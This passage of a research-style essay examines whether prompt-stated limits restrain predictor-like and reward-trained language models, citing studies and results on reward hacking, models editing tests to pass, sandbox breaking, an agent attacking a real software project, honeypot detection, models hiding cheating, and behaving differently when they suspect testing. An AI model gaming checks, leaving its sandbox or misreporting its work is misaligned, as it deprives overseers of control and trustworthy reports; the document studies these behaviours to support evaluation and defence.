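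Suppose, using invented numbers, that a predictor starts with a one in 10,000 chance that a manipulative AI wrote a given transit plan, and that such an AI would produce a brilliant plan half the time. If one human planner in ten could write a plan that good, seeing it raises the chance that the AI wrote it to only 0.05%. If one planner in a million could, the chance rises to 98%. The predictor would then continue the plan as a manipulative AI might, even if its training data contained no such AI, as long as it assigns some probability to one existing. The predictor wouldn't need to be very intelligent to give bad advice this way, since even a person doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence would be a poor source of advice.

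Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is to have the model predict humans working without AI, and to avoid asking for more than those humans could plausibly do. This limits what the system can achieve, but less than plain imitation does, because a predictor can continue the work of a person more skilled than anyone in its data, as long as such a person is believable.

Hubinger also thinks a predicted deceiver is easier to deal with than a real one. If a developer gives a predictor information that most deceptive AIs want a particular thing, the deceiver it predicts should start to want that too, whereas a real deceiver would keep its own goal. This works only if the predictor treats the information as true.

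### Prediction as a reason to plan

Another objection is that training for accurate prediction could itself produce an agent. *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a camera in an AI laboratory will show. Its predictions affect what people in the laboratory do, so it can lower its error by making the future easier to predict.

When a model is trained on a fixed record of past text, it can't make later predictions easier, because nothing it writes changes the text it has to predict. Even with live data, an output that sacrifices accurate predictions now for easier ones later adds to the current error, so ordinary training would weaken whatever produced it. This argument applies less well to a deceptively aligned agent, which would make no errors for training to correct.

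Hubinger and colleagues think such an agent is less likely to develop in a predictor than in a model trained to satisfy people. Human preferences are complicated, so training might more easily produce a model that has some other goal but works out what people want and acts accordingly. Prediction is a simple goal for any model that already understands the world, which removes much of the other goal's advantage in simplicity. But they note that the model also has to learn which stream of data it is predicting, and the safe version of that may be harder to specify than a dangerous agent's goal.

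They also accept that a good predictor of people must be able to work out long-term plans, because people make them. Later training the predictor on reward could lead it to use that ability directly.

### Agents that have learned to obey

Developers also train agents to follow instructions, and a reward-trained coding model may well edit locally when told to. The score in the second formula can include a penalty for ignoring the prompt. How reliably the agent obeys then depends on the penalty and how often it was applied during training.

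Suppose a global edit earns 3 extra points for speed but breaks an instruction, which loses 10 points if a checker notices. If the checker notices one violation in five, the expected penalty is 2 points, so training rewards breaking the instruction. Training rewards obedience if the checker notices half of them, because the expected penalty rises to 5 points. In either case, the agent may have learned to obey only where the checker could notice a violation.

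An agent trained well to obey its prompt could be safer than a predictor reading a prompt full of bad examples, which weakens the claim that prompts can't constrain trained agents. But that obedience has to come from training that included cases where obeying lowers the rest of the agent's score. A predictor can pick up a restriction that no trainer thought of, if the demonstrations make it clear.

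### The conditioning hypothesis

Most AI assistants begin as predictors and then go through further training, including on human feedback. The argument would still apply to them if they remained predictors and the training had the same effect as adding evidence to their prompts. Hubinger and colleagues call this idea the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

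There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. As Korbak and colleagues showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy under a KL penalty is a Bayesian update of the base model, with the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of steps. The update is easiest to see if the reward is β times the logarithm of the probability that the overseer approves. The best policy is then

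$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, P(\text{approve} \mid y)}{P(\text{approve})} = \pi_0(y \mid \text{approve})$$

which is exactly what the base model would predict after learning that the overseer approved.

Even exact conditioning isn't necessarily safe. Suppose the base model writes one exploit in a million memos, and the overseer approves every exploit but only half of ordinary memos. Conditioning on approval raises the exploit rate to two in a million. Keeping the same reward but making β 20 times smaller is like conditioning on 20 independent approvals, all with the same blind spot. The model still perfectly predicts memos that pass all 20 reviews, but 51% of those memos are exploits.

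The same feedback can also fit several characters. Hubinger and colleagues note that training a model for helpfulness might lead it to predict a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would score well.

The theorem describes only the best policy, which real training may not reach. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain and describe two ways it could be false.

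One possibility is that training repurposes part of the predictor. At first the model predicts what a helpful agent would do, using everything it has learned about such agents. Most of this isn't needed for a high reward, so training keeps only the part that searches for good plans, which now chooses the model's own actions. This is more likely if the outcome of training depends heavily on where it starts. Mixing ordinary prediction into the reward training, or adding a KL penalty, should help prevent this because the model then has to remain a general predictor.

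The possibility that training produces an agent with its own goal matters more if training tends to find the simplest successful model, wherever it starts. A prompt gives the predictor evidence without changing its weights, but training has to store the equivalent information there. Specifying exactly the right kind of helpful agent may take more information than specifying an agent that has a simple goal of its own and works out how to earn reward.

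The evidence so far supports a loose version of the hypothesis better than a strict one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already simulate. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways, as if it had inferred what sort of person writes such code. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then evidence of following instructions.

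But Marks and colleagues also found behaviour that a pure predictor shouldn't show. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between an innocent dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, and the result of a fair coin flip shouldn't depend on the assistant's preferences. Yet it wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 similar texts, the trained model generally favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while the untrained version usually gave the two sides about equal odds. Marks and colleagues say the assistant's traits may have leaked into other predictions, which would be a fairly mild departure from the hypothesis.

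Training might also change how the model switches between characters. In another of their examples, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The system as a whole would then deceive the user, even though that character is honest. Demonstrations give a model information about a character, so they might not affect a goal that exists only in how the model switches between characters.

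Training may also fix the character too firmly for a prompt to change. A comment on the LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* describes a system that no longer infers the author from the text and instead has a built-in assumption that it is a "helpful, harmless, honest chatbot". Bad examples in a prompt would then influence the system less, but so would good ones. Marks and colleagues expect more intensive training to leave more room for goals that don't belong to any character, though they had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

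### What carries over to amplification

In imitative amplification, a prompt can restrain the model by way of the overseer it imitates. If the prompt contains five local edits, a perfect copy does what the assisted overseer would do after reading them, and a sensible overseer would edit locally. This doesn't require *M* to choose between several demonstrators. But if the overseer would search for the fastest edit regardless of those examples, a perfect copy does so too.

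The argument weakens over repeated rounds, because *M* learns from answers that other models helped to write. Hubinger and colleagues warn that *M* may then predict an AI instead of a person, or predict itself. If it predicts itself, any answer it gives is a correct prediction. They also describe a harmless case, in which *M* predicts what amplification will eventually produce. *M* may then reach that result sooner, and the result should be as safe as amplification itself. This reasoning fails if one model in the series starts to predict a malicious AI pretending to take part, because later models would be predicting a process that includes that AI. If the overseer allows circular questions, early predictions could also determine which fixed point the process reaches.

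In arbitrary amplification, selecting by score can reduce or cancel this benefit. The first predictor in the code example makes a global edit 1.5% of the time on ordinary tasks. If a developer draws 100 edits and keeps the fastest, and every global edit is faster than every local one, the developer will keep a global edit 78% of the time. With only four draws, this falls to about 6%, compared with 68% for four draws without demonstrations in the prompt. Demonstrations therefore work well when combined with a tight limit on selection.

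A developer can also put the desired score in the prompt of a *decision transformer*, a model that learns to predict actions from the reward that followed them. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a quantiliser, because the developer can ask for good work without asking for the best possible. The method becomes more dangerous than ordinary reward training if a careless user requests a score far above any in the training data.

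## How to test whether limits in the prompt hold

A developer can test a limit directly by giving the model tasks where breaking the limit gives it an advantage, both with and without the limit in the prompt, and counting how often the model breaks it. The resulting rates apply only to those tasks. The developer can better predict what the model will do under other limits by knowing whether it treats its prompt as evidence about who is writing, as a predictor does. Hubinger suggests three tests for this in a post on agents and predictors.

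### Examples of the model's own poor work

The first test fills the prompt with badly done tasks, presented as the model's own earlier work, and then sets a new task. A predictor should do worse as the number of bad examples grows, while an agent that is trying to do well should not. The developer should also run the test with the same number of good examples, to check that the drop in quality isn't caused by the length of the prompt.

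Many language models behave like predictors on this test. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models working through a long task made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes, and larger models were no more resistant. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers. When the models then answered wrongly, they repeated a mistake from the prompt more than 75% of the time. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would match any one earlier mistake a third of the time.

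Qwen3 in thinking mode passed the same test. Its accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed stable even when every earlier answer in its history was wrong. The model may have worked out each answer from scratch, so the result does not show that training in reasoning had turned a predictor into an agent. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from their failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on some step-by-step tasks, but less often on a set of logic questions.

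The position of the bad material also matters. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), large reasoning models were nearly perfect at recognising an irrelevant thought as unhelpful, but they struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thought into the models' reasoning.

The poor work in the prompt should break rules rather than contain arithmetic errors, so that the test separates character from skill. A programmer who can make a global edit can usually make a local one, so lack of skill wouldn't explain why a model copies the global edits. An agent might also take the examples as a sign of what the user wants, so the developer can repeat the test with a sentence saying that the user rejected the earlier work. An agent that had misread the user's wishes should then improve. A predictor might improve too, since people often do better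 after a complaint, so this control is useful but not decisive.

### Information about similar systems

In the second test, the tester tells the model what most systems like it do. Suppose two models put the cost table first in 20% of their transit memos. When told that most helpful assistants put it first, model A does so 80% of the time and model B 45% of the time. The odds rise 16-fold for A and about threefold for B, so A behaves more like a predictor of helpful assistants.

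Hubinger points out that an agent that wants to help would also respond to this information, so B's change doesn't show that B is partly a predictor. Nobody knows how much such an agent should change, so the test can only rank models that received the same information. The test works best with habits that make little difference to the user, because an agent has less reason to adopt them.

The model also has to believe the information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognise a test. In one selected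 transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

The researchers instead trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

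| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints come from a single training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the later one, roughly as expected if reward training makes a model give more weight to what scores well. But the early checkpoint was not especially trustworthy, since it broke the promise well over 40% of the time before it learned from either set of documents. Training most clearly changed what the promise-keeping depended on.

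A predictor that simulates a reward-seeking character might produce the same numbers, because the method measures what behaviour depends on but doesn't show how the model produces it.

Højmark and colleagues varied beliefs about graders, users and developers. A developer could adapt the method to Hubinger's test by adding two sets of documents about other AI systems, one saying that most of them use a certain coding style and the other saying that most avoid it. A predictor of AI systems should respond strongly to these documents, but an agent trained on reward should respond more to documents about the grader.

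### Sampling for rare behaviour

The third test is to run one prompt many times. By the same formula as for an exploit in best-of-*n* sampling, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Behaviour that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of detection.

Hubinger's version uses a *honeypot*, a situation that makes misbehaviour look safe from detection. Suppose that 99% of deceptive AIs would see through a particular honeypot. A model that really is a deceptive agent is one member of that group and will most likely see through the honeypot every time, so the developer learns little more from 300 attempts than from one. A model that is only predicting what deceptive AIs would do draws on the whole group, including the 1% that are fooled, so it would probably misbehave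 at least once in 300 attempts.

Repeating one honeypot is therefore a good way to expose a predictor, but exposing an agent takes many different ones. Even then, an agent that recognises one honeypot may recognise others designed the same way.

A low but steady rate of misbehaviour doesn't prove that the model is a predictor. An agent's answers are also partly random, and an agent might recognise the honeypot on most attempts but not all. The samples may not be independent either. If all 300 continue the same half-finished transcript, they share whatever went wrong in it. Starting from such a transcript is still useful for finding out how a known failure happened.

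Checking errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag about three out of 300 answers from a model that never misbehaves, so someone has to read the flagged answers.

### What happens when developers forbid gaming

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described one of the first direct tests of a prohibition on a reward-trained model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It found that o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR then took one task from the second set, added different sentences to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. It counted how often o3's first response described a plan to game the score. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking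 in AI*, a report for MIRI.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game the score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. The differences between the rows therefore mean very little, but clearly none of the sentences came close to stopping the behaviour. o3 didn't seem to misunderstand the task. When METR asked whether one such plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times.

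In other experiments, the prompt's wording made a large difference on some tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming problems and changed their tests to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so every pass counts as cheating. The loosest prompts told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to look for faulty tests, stop if it found any, and explain the fault. The strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on a set of short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger software projects.

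Anthropic runs a similar test with impossible coding tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, and those for Opus 4.7 from the website AllThings.How.

| Model | Test | Looser prompt or no prohibition | Strict prompt or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short problems | Over 85% | 33% |
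| GPT-5 | Software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Software projects | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cheated equally often when nobody told them not to, but prohibiting cheating reduced it much more in Opus 4.7. A developer can therefore make a model obey a limit more often without making it cheat less when the limit is absent. This result counts against the simple claim that prompts can't restrain trained agents. It is also a reason to test both with and without the limit, since neither test alone would have revealed the difference.

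A prohibition can also increase cheating. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with the prohibition. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%.

Limits tend to hold better when the model has an honest way to finish. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help when they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating rate on the software projects fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) similarly found that giving models a way out of impossible tasks greatly reduced gaming in models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on gaming in the others or slightly increased it.

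Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried forbidding the specific exploit in each of eight settings, five of which involved no coding. This reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed the tasks anyway. Gaming fell almost to zero in a simulated sales job, where a model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales, but fell much less on programming problems with a faulty test. The researchers expect such prohibitions to work less well in real use, because a developer can't name an exploit that nobody has discovered.

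Removing the opportunity to cheat often works better than forbidding cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) restricted access to files, checked each step and protected the scoring system. Across 13 models, gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success on the tasks hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Zhong and colleagues nearly eliminated cheating by hiding the tests, but their models also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those problems but stopped only some of the cheating.

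Thaman also found that models gamed hard tasks more often than easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard tasks, but they gamed 1.8% and 1.2% of harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat. These increases are too small to be convincing separately, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A developer should therefore test a limit on tasks as hard as the ones the model will face in use.

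### Does reward training weaken the limit?

Most comparisons between models can't answer this, because the models differ in size, data and much else. Three come closer.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late o3 | The model and the training run | Amount of reward training | Effect of beliefs about the grader grows from 16 to 78 points |
| Four pairs of open-weight models | Each pair's starting model and size | Further training in reasoning, including its data | Gaming rises by 32% to 170% |
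| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Architecture and pretraining | All later training | 0.6% gaming for V3, 13.9% for R1-Zero |

The o3 comparison is the cleanest. For the four pairs, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested each model before and after training that was mainly reinforcement learning. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat.

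The OLMo pair is especially relevant to imitative amplification because the earlier version had learned by copying reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both of which had gone through reward training. This pair had the smallest increase, 32%, perhaps because the earlier version had already picked up some gaming from those models. If so, *M* could acquire the habits of a reward-trained model without receiving any reward, just by copying answers that such a model wrote.

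Thaman's comparison shows a much larger difference, with R1-Zero gaming more than V3 in all four groups of tasks. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore received more reward training but also was not trained on the examples of good behaviour, and Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reward.

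These results are good evidence that reward training makes gaming more common. Pfau's claim is instead about how much a prompt reduces gaming. Thaman's prompts contained no prohibition. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report the effect of prohibitions for frontier models, but not for their before-and-after pairs. The o3 study includes a promise, but it compares beliefs about the grader, not runs with and without the promise.

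A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one to copy the assisted overseer's answers and the other from the overseer's scores. The developer would then measure how often each model's answers show gaming, with and without a prohibition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prohibition reduces gaming from 10% to 2% in the copying model and from 40% to 20% in the scoring model. The scoring model's rate falls by more percentage points (20 against 8), but the copying model's rate falls by a larger factor (five against two). The developer should choose the measure in advance, because otherwise the same results could support the claim that the prohibition works better in either model.

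### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then leaves that request out when the model is in use. The aim is for the model to learn the useful part of its training data without learning to misbehave when not asked to.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English if that sentence was left out of the prompt, but it still often used capitals.

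Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently tried the method on cheating. They trained a small Qwen model only on programs written to pass one visible test and fail others. When the training prompts asked for programs of this kind, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model did better than before training.

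The predictor view offers a natural explanation. Suppose that when nobody asks for a cheating program, a careful programmer writes one 1% of the time and a dishonest programmer does so 50% of the time. Each unrequested cheat then multiplies the odds that the programmer is dishonest by 50. If the probability of dishonesty starts at 1%, two such examples raise it to 96%. But if the prompt asks for a cheat, the careful programmer might comply 90% of the time and the dishonest one 95%. Even ten examples would then raise that probability only from 1% to 1.7%.

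Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

The meaning of the prompt clearly matters, as the predictor view suggests. The experiments count against the simpler explanation that the model learns to cheat whenever it sees a particular sentence, regardless of meaning. In both studies, irrelevant instructions worked much less well than relevant ones. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

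Some results fit less well. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the Qwen model didn't follow any of their cheating prompts before training, and the prompts still protected it. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. In preventing sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

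Some prompts can also still bring out the behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues inoculated models against the broad misalignment that can follow from training on insecure code. The prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out the misalignment, although the prompt had never appeared in training and asks only for bad code. This is a particular concern with a predictor, since a prompt can restore a character that training had kept from appearing in ordinary use. Developers should therefore test an inoculated model with both ordinary prompts and ones that resemble the inoculation.

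Both studies used supervised training, so their results apply more to models that learn by copying than to models that learn from reward. According to Rogero, Anthropic also had some success with inoculation during reinforcement learning, where ordinary training on human feedback had removed misbehaviour from casual chat but not from complex tasks. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation as one defence among several. However, safety-trained models may refuse the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and proposed adapters, small sets of extra weights, as an alternative.

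In approval-based amplification, a developer who knows that the overseer doesn't notice when memos leave out maintenance costs could add a sentence to *M*'s training prompt allowing memos to leave them out, then remove it when *M* is deployed. The copies of *M* that help the overseer should also run without that sentence, or their advice will leave out maintenance costs too. Like a specific prohibition, this works only for flaws that somebody has already noticed.

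### Do current agents keep to authorised tasks?

By Anthropic's own measure, its agents became much better at staying within limits during 2026. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to confine the model, and most of the tasks could not be completed without leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

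| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is also Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so lack of skill doesn't explain why it stays inside. The table can't show which change in training was responsible, because successive models differ in many ways.

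The rates are also much higher than in ordinary use, where few tasks require an escape. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. It found the model working around safeguards, or launching helpers with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. But Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A limit in the prompt is weaker if the model accepts a later, unverified claim that someone has lifted it, so a developer should include such claims in the tests.

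Limits can fail badly. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes a review of one such failure by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network, but it attacked a real software project after its first attempts failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic had disabled the safeguards it uses in general releases.

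AISI found that the model often continued after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated. A rule against attacking real systems does little if the model can conclude that everything it encounters is simulated, so the developer should also check how the model interprets its situation.

Other evaluators found a lot of gaming in 2026. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of one set of tasks in about 80% of attempts. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it. A developer therefore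 can't replace these measurements by asking the agent whether it kept to the rules.

The improvements are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed this suspicion. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

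Developers can repeat that experiment on newer models and sample completions from real use, where the model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. If a violation occurs once in 10,000 completions, a monitor that recognises it would find about 100 cases in a million.
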